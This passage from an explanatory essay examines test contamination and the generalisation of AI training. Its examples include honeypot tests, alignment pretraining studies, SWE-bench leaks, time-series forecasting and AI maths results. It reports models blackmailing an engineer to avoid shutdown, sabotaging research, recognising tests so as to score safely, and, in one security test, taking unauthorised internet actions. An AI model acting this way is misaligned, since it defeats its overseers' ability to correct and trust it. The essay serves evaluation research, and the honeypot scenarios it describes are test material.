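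3. Fine-tune another copy of the strong model on correct labels, to find out how well it could do.

Their main measure is the *performance gap recovered*:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{weak-to-strong score} - \text{weak score}}{\text{strong ceiling} - \text{weak score}}.$$

If the weak model scores 60%, and the strong model scores 75% when trained on the weak model's labels and 90% when trained on correct ones, the PGR is 15/30, or 0.5. A strong model that merely copied the weak model would get a PGR of zero.

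When its teacher was about as capable as GPT-2, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap on language tasks. An extra training term that encouraged confident predictions raised this to nearly 80%. Results were much poorer for reward modelling, which here meant predicting which chatbot answers people would prefer.

Burns and colleagues hoped the weak model's labels would draw out knowledge the strong model already had, and did not expect them to add any. They warned that their experiment might make this too easy because pretraining text contains many examples of people doing these tasks well, a problem they call *pretraining leakage*. Pretraining text would contain no such examples of superhuman knowledge, so a future model's might be harder to draw out. They also warned that future models will probably be good at imitating human judgements, including the errors, whereas GPT-4 may have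 been poor at imitating a small model's errors.

Later research has mostly addressed other parts of the problem. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives bounds on the strong model's error and traces the main limits to the weak model and the training objective. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) mentions an experiment in which its model Claude looked for better ways to train strong models with weak teachers. Better bounds and training methods cannot remove the leakage. Removing it would require pretraining a strong model without good human examples of the task, much as Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained CLIP without drawings.

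### Training close to the test and far from it

In 2025, Anthropic published a set of *honeypots*, fictional tests that tempt a model to misbehave. In one, an AI agent can avoid being shut down by blackmailing an engineer. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports a blackmail rate of up to 96% for Claude Opus 4.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) compared ways to fix this. They fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on several datasets and averaged its rate of misbehaviour over three honeypots: blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

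| Added training data | Size | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar honeypots in which the model behaves well | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same, with the model explaining its ethical reasons | about 30 million | 3% |
| More of the same | about 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face an ethical dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

The last two datasets worked equally well on the honeypots, so those scores alone would have made the two models look equally safe. The models differed on Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, which covers a wider range of misbehaviour. Training on honeypots did not reduce misalignment there, while the model trained on advice did best of those compared.

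The advice data differs from the honeypot tests in form, because a user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice, with no tools to misuse. The subject matter is much more similar, because in both, whoever faces the dilemma could reach a reasonable goal by breaking rules or evading oversight. So the result shows transfer from advising to acting, within a fairly narrow range of ethical problems.

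Distance from the test can't be the whole reason the advice worked, either. Claude had rewritten each answer to fit its *constitution*, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. When the researchers skipped this step, the rate of misbehaviour was 19%, barely lower than with no added training. The format and dilemmas were the same, so this is good evidence that the content of the answers mattered. But the honeypot data had not gone through the same rewriting, so its failure on the wider assessment may partly reflect weaker answers.

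The researchers also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs behaving well, then on ordinary chat. Training on a large set of these documents and stories cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. This training was further from the test than the advice was, because many of the stories were about ordinary difficult conversations and none specifically targeted blackmail or the other honeypots. In a separate experiment with a smaller Claude model, the benefit of the documents lasted through reinforcement learning.

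Kutasov and colleagues think the blackmail came mainly from pretraining. They think the model treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs in such stories do. In support of this, Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more in one honeypot when the AI had a name other than Claude. The two models they mainly used finished pretraining before Anthropic published the tests, so the pretraining data could not have included copies of the published scenarios, but it could have included decades of fiction with similar plots.

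### Scores of zero

Anthropic reported in May 2026 that every Claude model from Haiku 4.5 onward had scored zero on the blackmail test, and that Sonnet 4.5 had scored close to zero. The Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 results were not zero-shot, because both models had trained on synthetic honeypots. In situations far from this training, Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5, which had not trained on the honeypots.

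The talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* recounts that Sonnet 4.5 had also become much better at recognising tests. When researchers suppressed the model's internal signal for being tested, its misalignment score rose from 0% to 8%, according to *Balancing Rigor and Utility*. This is a form of task familiarity, and it is more troubling here than in a science quiz, where a model that has learnt the format still has to know some science to score well. A model that recognises a honeypot can score perfectly without being any safer outside one.

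The later models' scores of zero are better evidence because those models did not train on honeypots. The scores still aren't fully independent of the test, because Kutasov and colleagues tried many datasets and judged them partly by the resulting honeypot scores. The honeypots therefore worked like development tests, which the Tülu and OLMo teams keep separate from their unseen tests.

In *Interpretability team priorities update*, written in December, Lindsey (2026) gives a less encouraging summary of Anthropic's experience. Lindsey writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the May results, which came from the best of many attempts, but it suggests that developers should not expect transfer like that from the advice data by default.

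An outside replication of OpenAI research had similarly mixed results. OpenAI had reported that reinforcement learning on realistic scenarios, with rewards for traits such as truthfulness, improved behaviour broadly. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, rebuilt the experiment with public data. Training improved the open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B on held-out subjects and on separate alignment benchmarks, but the effects on other models were much weaker. Samyani and Jozdien suspect their data was not good enough for those models, or that newer models had less room to improve.

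### Changing what pretraining says about AI

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested the effect of pretraining directly by comparing four models with 6.9 billion parameters, each pretrained on about 550 billion tokens from known sources. The first was trained on ordinary web text. For the second, the researchers filtered out most discussion of AI, which removed about 9% of the documents. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents about AIs facing high-stakes choices. The AIs in these documents behaved well for one model and badly for the other.

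Each scenario in the test offers two actions, one aligned and one misaligned. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 2,671 questions from articles and similar sources and 1,503 from textbooks. The synthetic documents covered only the article questions, with about 2,800 documents of each type per question. The table shows how often each base model chose the misaligned action.

| Pretraining data | Article questions | Textbook questions |
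|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

The 9% on the article questions is a contaminated score, because thousands of training documents describe each scenario, or one like it, and give the aligned choice with reasons. The textbook questions are a fairer test, and the improvement on them was nearly as large (34 points compared with 36), so memorised scenarios can't explain most of the gain. But the textbook questions have the same author, the same two-option form and much the same subjects as the article questions, so the gain could still be shallow generalisation, confined to questions of this type.

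The documents in the third row are an unusually good control. They match the fourth row's documents in situations, styles and quantity, but differ in what the AI chooses. Training on them had no effect on the textbook questions, so the improvement in the fourth row did not come merely from training on more text about AI.

The evidence that bad examples make a model worse is less clear. Guessing gives 50% on this test, so a model at 51% has no evident preference for misaligned actions, though it has lost the slight preference for aligned ones that ordinary text produced. Removing discussion of AI lowered the rate of misaligned choices on both sets of questions, which suggests that such discussion in ordinary web text does some harm.

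All four models then went through the same fine-tuning, which included about 150,000 safety examples, and further training on pairs of better and worse answers. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model pretrained on good examples chose misaligned actions on 9% of the article questions, compared with 34% for the model pretrained on ordinary text. The advantage therefore remained after this training, at least on the questions that the documents had covered.

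The model pretrained on bad examples also ended up better than the one pretrained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for later training to target. A developer who judged the pretraining data by the base model's score would have ranked these two models in the wrong order. Bad examples added late in training, however, had a lasting harmful effect.

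The later training transferred poorly in one case, slightly raising the rate of misaligned choices in the model pretrained on good examples. The researchers attribute this to a mismatch in subject matter, since the safety examples were mostly about refusing harmful or toxic requests, while the test was about deception and seeking power. Pretraining on good examples also failed to prevent *emergent misalignment*, in which a model trained on narrowly unsafe data starts to misbehave in unrelated situations.

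Each model took about 20,000 hours of processor time, so the researchers trained only one of each kind and can't say how much the results would vary between runs. Their models were also too weak to work as agents. The test measures which of two described actions a model picks, and a stronger model might pick the right one but act differently when it has tools.

### What would support a strong claim

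Suppose a company trains a model to give honest advice about dilemmas at work and wants to claim that this makes it safe as an agent. Researchers could test it at increasing distances from the training: on new requests for advice, in chats where the model itself has something to hide, on tasks where it could delete a rival system's files, and during long unsupervised jobs that don't resemble a test. They would also need a placebo model, trained on the same requests with answers of the same length that leave out the ethics. The effect of the training at distance $d$ is then

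$$G(d) = m_{\text{placebo}}(d) - m_{\text{trained}}(d),$$

where $m$ is the rate of misbehaviour. The claim would extend only to distances at which $G$ is clearly above zero. If the placebo model hardly ever misbehaves at some distance, the test there can't show a benefit, and researchers need a harder one.

Repeating this with base models whose pretraining data differs in a known way would show how much the result depends on the text about AI in that data. People who had no part in choosing the training data should write the more distant tests, so that nobody can tailor the training to those tests. The two most detailed studies each meet some of these conditions.

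| Condition | Kutasov and colleagues | Tice and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Graded distance | Several training sets at different distances, and a wider assessment | Two sets of similar questions |
| Placebo | Partial: advice without the final rewriting | Good: the same situations with the opposite choice |
| Known pretraining data | No | Yes |
| Tests written by others | No, mainly Anthropic's own | Only a personality questionnaire |

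Outside testing can reveal failures that a developer's own tests miss. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet. The institute had deliberately given internet access to the model, which was running without its usual cyber safeguards. Anthropic attributes this incident and three similar ones partly to poor operational security and partly to two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Such incidents show that a failure is possible, but a comparison model is needed to tell whether safety training had made it rarer.

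## Can new, altered or private tests settle the question?

Outsiders who test a model usually can't inspect its training data, but they can try to use questions that were not in it. Each of the four common ways to do this leaves some kinds of overlap in place.

| Remedy | What it rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Questions written after the training cutoff | Copies of those questions | Older questions with the same content, and practice with the format |
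| A freshly written copy of an old test | Memorised answers to the old questions | Practice on the same kind of question, and a difference in difficulty |
| Altered versions of known questions | Answers recited from memory | A memorised method, and a difference in difficulty |
| A private test set | Copies on the public web | Similar public material, leaks through use, and faults that outsiders can't check |

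### New exams with old questions

A training cutoff keeps out facts that didn't exist yet. In July 2026, a mathematician at Anthropic used the AI model Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem in algebra. In *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere*, Cook (2026) describes asking Claude a couple of days later whether most mathematicians had believed the conjecture. Claude replied that the premise was wrong, because nobody had found a counterexample.

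Most test questions aren't about new facts, though. An exam written after the cutoff may still have semantic duplicates in the training data, especially if its questions are simple, and the model may have learned its format from older quizzes. Comparing scores on older and newer tests doesn't isolate the effect of exposure either, because the newer tests may be harder, as in Li and Flanigan's comparison.

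### Rewriting a school maths test

Two studies from 2024 tested how much of models' GSM8K scores came from having seen its problems. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) introduced GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems. People wrote them without help from a language model and matched them to GSM8K on number of steps, size of answers and human solve rate. When other people tried to pick out one GSM1k problem mixed with four from GSM8K, they succeeded about 22% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing.

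Accuracy on GSM1k was up to 8% lower than on GSM8K, and the Phi and Mistral models did worse on the new problems at almost every size. The leading models of the time showed little or no drop. Models that gave a higher probability to the text of GSM8K problems tended to have larger drops, which suggests partial memorisation. But the relationship was only moderate (squared rank correlation 0.36), so something else probably contributed. For example, developers may have trained on similar problems or kept the model version that scored best on GSM8K.

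A small drop in score from the old test to a new one shows that the old score is a fair estimate of how the model does on new problems of the same kind. It doesn't show that the model never trained on the old test, because a model that can solve nearly all new problems would score only slightly higher on problems it had already seen.

*GSM-Symbolic* (2024) altered the old problems instead. The researchers turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates, with blanks for names and numbers, and generated 50 versions of each. Average accuracy fell by only 0.3 points for OpenAI's GPT-4o, from 95.2% to 94.9%, but by up to 9.2 points for other models. Changing the numbers lowered accuracy more than changing the names. Some models also scored up to 15 points higher on their best set of 100 problems than on their worst, which the researchers took as a sign that the models match patterns instead of reasoning.

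Chance could explain much of that variation. For a model that solves 85% of problems, the standard deviation of its score on a set of 100 is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.85 \times 0.15}{100}} \approx 0.036,$$

or 3.6 points. The best and worst of 50 such sets would then differ by about 16 points on average, or somewhat less if there are problems the model always solves.

The fall in average accuracy is better evidence, since it covers 5,000 problems, but new numbers can make a problem harder. "Seven pencils cost £1.61. How much do 23 pencils cost?" has the same structure as the question about three pencils for 45p, but the arithmetic is much more awkward. People who write school problems tend to choose neat numbers, and a random generator may not.

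In another experiment, the researchers added a remark to the problems that sounds relevant but isn't. One problem asks how many kiwis someone picked over three days and mentions that five of them were smaller than average. Some models subtracted the five. Accuracy fell by 17.5% to 65.7%. This is a serious weakness, but it isn't evidence of memorisation, because a model that had never seen GSM8K could make the same mistake.

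The drop from an old test to a new one therefore has two parts:

$$s_{\text{old}} - s_{\text{new}} = m + h,$$

where $m$ is the advantage from exposure to the old test and $h$ is the effect of harder questions. The GSM1k researchers tried to make $h$ zero by matching difficulty. Where that isn't possible, the fall for an unexposed model can serve as an estimate of $h$, as with the coding sessions at PayPal. Suppose one model falls from 82% to 72%, and an unexposed model of similar ability falls from 75% to 69%. The second fall puts $h$ at six points, which leaves four for $m$.

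Both studies tested models that are now old, and GSM8K is too easy to separate the best current ones. Small models that Schaeffer and colleagues had trained on copies of the harder MATH test failed when its problems were altered, but Qwen2.5-Math-7B did not, even though it can reproduce many of the originals from memory. A model that has memorised test problems can evidently also have learned how to solve them.

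### Why OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified

The same problem has affected software engineering tests of more recent models. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. In each task, the model gets a description of a fault and the code as it was before the repair, and must write a repair that passes hidden tests. OpenAI released the set in August 2024, after experts had reviewed 1,699 tasks from the original benchmark. In February 2026, it stopped reporting scores on the set and advised other developers to do the same.

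OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that many of the benchmark's hidden tests were faulty. Engineers examined 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or about 82 tasks. For example, one set of tests requires a function called "get_annotation", a name that the task description never mentions. The faulty tasks make up about 16% of the benchmark, so a model that solved every task except these would score about 84%. The best score had already reached 80.9%.

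Models had also trained on the solutions. OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every task, trying different approaches over 15 turns. For some tasks, each of the three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the task description. In the clearest cases, another model checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much.

Faulty tests increase the advantage of exposure. If the tests require a name that the description leaves out, a model without exposure will nearly always fail, while one that has memorised the repair can pass, so $a-b$ is close to 1. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its reasoning on one of them, it recalled a parameter called "edit_only", which the tests required. The parameter also appears in the public release notes for a later version of the software, so deleting every copy of the benchmark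 from the training data would not have removed that information.

OpenAI concludes that gains on SWE-bench Verified increasingly reflect exposure to the benchmark during training. It doesn't estimate how many points exposure adds, and a model that remembers a repair might have been able to work it out anyway. The research organisation Epoch AI also labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

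OpenAI at first recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. According to the software company Tessl, it has 1,865 longer tasks from public, held-out and commercial code. OpenAI's probing found fewer and milder leaks in it, and no model could reproduce a complete repair from memory. But the best pass rate on the 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and a second audit found many faulty tasks. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and withdraws its recommendation.

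If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Exposure could explain some of those passes, but so could tests that are too weak to reject an incomplete repair. Reviewers found such tests in 4% to 9% of the tasks, depending on the review method.

OpenAI now wants experienced developers to write new tasks for benchmarks, instead of collecting tasks from public projects. It had earlier pointed to GDPval, a set of professional tasks that experts write privately. Keeping a task private stops copies from spreading, but its subject can still be familiar. A private task about a popular web framework, for example, concerns code the model has probably read. Outsiders also can't check a private test for faults, and at OpenAI finding them took at least five engineers per task.

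A private test may not stay private, either, because running it on a closed model means sending the questions to the developer. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*, reports that by default OpenAI doesn't train on data from business customers, and that personal users can opt out. The protection therefore depends on the account's type and settings.

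### Forecasting values that don't exist yet

Forecasting allows a stronger guarantee, because models can be tested on outcomes that haven't happened yet. Developers now pretrain large forecasting models on many *time series* (sequences of measurements, such as hourly electricity demand) and test them zero-shot on other series. Most of these tests still use historical data.

*Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* (Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues, 2025) traced the data behind 22 such models. Only 6% of the 401 datasets it identified had never been part of any model's training data. For example, Lag-Llama's developers pretrained it on a dataset of Australian electricity demand that other teams used as a zero-shot test for Chronos and TimesFM. Those two results may be sound, but comparing them with Lag-Llama's on the same dataset would be unfair. Overlap is also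 hard to spot because people change datasets' names, scales or time intervals when they copy them. The same electricity records appear as "Electricity" in two collections and as "ECL" in a third.

Information can leak between different series that cover the same period. Meyer and colleagues describe an experiment in which a model forecast passenger numbers on the Madrid metro without training on any metro data. Its average error was 439 when its training data on buses, trains and roads stopped before the test period, and 248 when that data also covered the test period.

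More recent data might improve forecasts for other reasons, but a second experiment makes that explanation less likely. Meyer and colleagues trained two versions of a small model on seven stock indices and several hundred unrelated series. The stock data ended in December 2019 for one version and in December 2020 for the other. Both then forecast the S&P 500, an American index in neither training set, through 2020. Until 1 May, which includes the COVID-19 crash, the version with later data had an average error of about 190, against 217 for the other. After that, the errors were almost identical, at 108.3 and 108.7. The extra data apparently helped only with the shock that all the markets shared. The experiment covered one event and one small model, so the size of the effect in larger models is unknown.

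Meyer and colleagues propose that every test value should be later than the newest training data of any model in the comparison. *TS-Arena* (2025) describes a public platform that does this in rounds:

1. The platform gives every participant the latest values of a set of series.
2. Participants submit forecasts for the next day or the next three days.
3. Submissions close before the next value appears, in some rounds after only about 15 minutes.
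4. When the real values arrive, the platform calculates each model's error relative to that of a naive forecast.

The platform compares two models only on rounds that both entered, so a new model can join at any time. Its first year covered energy data, such as demand, generation and prices.

This procedure rules out both copied answers and leaks between series, as long as the values are unknown when submissions close. Electricity prices need care because "day-ahead" markets set them the day before they apply. The model may still have trained on earlier data from the same series, such as years of demand from the same power grid. A good result shows that the model can forecast that grid's future demand, which is what most users need, but it is weaker evidence that the model could forecast a kind of series it has never encountered.

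### Problems that nobody had solved

An unsolved mathematical problem has a similar advantage, because the training data can't contain a solution that nobody has written. But some problems listed as open have already been solved. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that 111 problems on a website devoted to the mathematician Paul Erdős changed from "open" to "solved" between January 2024 and August 2025, and that some of the solutions were years old.

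An overlooked solution is much less likely for a problem as famous as the Jacobian conjecture. It concerns maps that use polynomials to send each point in a space to another point. The *Jacobian determinant* of such a map describes how it stretches space near each point. If the determinant is a constant other than zero, the map is reversible near every point, and the conjecture says that it is then reversible as a whole. The new counterexample is a map $F$ in three dimensions whose determinant is −2 everywhere, although

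$$F(0, 0, -\tfrac{1}{4}) = F(1, -\tfrac{3}{2}, \tfrac{13}{2}) = F(-1, \tfrac{3}{2}, \tfrac{13}{2}) = (-\tfrac{1}{4}, 0, 0).$$

The map sends three different points to the same point, so the output doesn't determine the input. The conjecture is therefore false in three or more dimensions, but it remains open in two.

Checking that the map is a counterexample takes only a short calculation, but finding it was much harder. The mathematician Terence Tao explains in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that about 1,300 coefficients of the determinant must be zero, far more than the number a designer can adjust. He thinks a brute-force search would be highly unlikely to find such a map. There was also no solution to recall, so this is strong evidence that a model can succeed without having seen the answer.

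The counterexample isn't evidence that the model worked without familiar material. Tao reconstructs the map by multiplying simple polynomials and using standard tools of algebra, which are surely in the training data. People were involved too. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), who checked the map with proof software in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, note that the announcement credits a person, Akhil Mathew, with prompting the question and Claude Fable with work leading to the map.

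There have been other successes like this. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. The ranking depends on mathematicians' papers, so the list is not just a selection of problems that suit AI. Counterexamples made up only a fifth of the AI results among the top 300, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade, so the models aren't succeeding mainly by searching for counterexamples.

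A count of solved problems doesn't show how often models fail, but OpenAI's October 2026 release of results gives some idea. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI posed about 4,000 open problems to its model and published results on 372. OpenAI classed 63% of these results as full solutions, or about 6% of the problems posed. It released the prompts for only ten results, so outsiders can't judge how much guidance the model had on the others.

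Some of the solutions use known techniques in unexpected places. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer recognises a favourite trick, which replaces a geometric space with an object from another field, ergodic theory. The trick and two recent papers that rely on it appear in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that Sauer considers as far apart as they could be. Applying a known technique where nobody else had is also a form of generalisation.

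Sometimes even the people involved can't say who supplied the main idea. Epoch AI keeps a benchmark of unsolved problems and counts a problem as "solved by AI" only if AI clearly contributed the core ideas. It left out one solution because an author said it would probably be impossible to draw a sharp line between the human and AI reasoning.

### Could unpublished work have reached the model?

Even if no solution has been published, a model may have had access to unpublished work. This possibility is central to the dispute over the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. In September 2026, OpenAI published a proof that a smooth outside force can make the equations produce infinite speeds in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how a group of about 10,000 AI agents, which could read a stored copy of the internet, found the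 proof in 88 hours. OpenAI's staff gave different versions of the problem to different groups and passed useful findings between them. The staff also moved more agents to the problem after a smaller group had solved a related problem about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity.

The general strategy was already public. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* traces it to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had used a non-smooth force to produce infinite speeds in the Euler equations. The European Mathematical Society (2026) also describes OpenAI's solution as closely related to earlier published work.

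Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician behind the Jacobian counterexample, had been extending the same strategy. They had an unpublished proof for the Euler equations with a smooth force, and had put their drafts into OpenAI's coding tool, Codex. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* reports that Buckmaster became suspicious when he heard that OpenAI's proof also used a force, because almost nobody else was known to be working that way. He asked whether the model had trained on the drafts and says he got no answer. He also says it is unclear whether OpenAI used them, and he does not accuse anyone.

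OpenAI acknowledges that it started work after hearing a rumour, which it later connected to the two mathematicians. It denies that its researchers or agents saw their work before publication, and says the proofs differ significantly. It first said it could not rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models, though it thought this unlikely. Smithsonian Magazine reports that OpenAI later said Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the previous two months could not have influenced the system, even through training.

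Comparing the proofs can't settle this. According to Scientific American, OpenAI says it used different means for the Euler equations, but its Navier–Stokes proof followed a method similar to the pair's. That similarity could come from leaked drafts or from the published papers that both teams used. The rumour may also have helped by suggesting that such a problem was within reach.

Buckmaster and Alpöge had not solved this version of the Navier–Stokes problem, so the drafts did not contain the whole answer. If the model did see them, it would have had help with an important step but would still have had to complete the proof. Outsiders can't check whether the drafts were in OpenAI's training data, and Buckmaster has called for an independent investigation.
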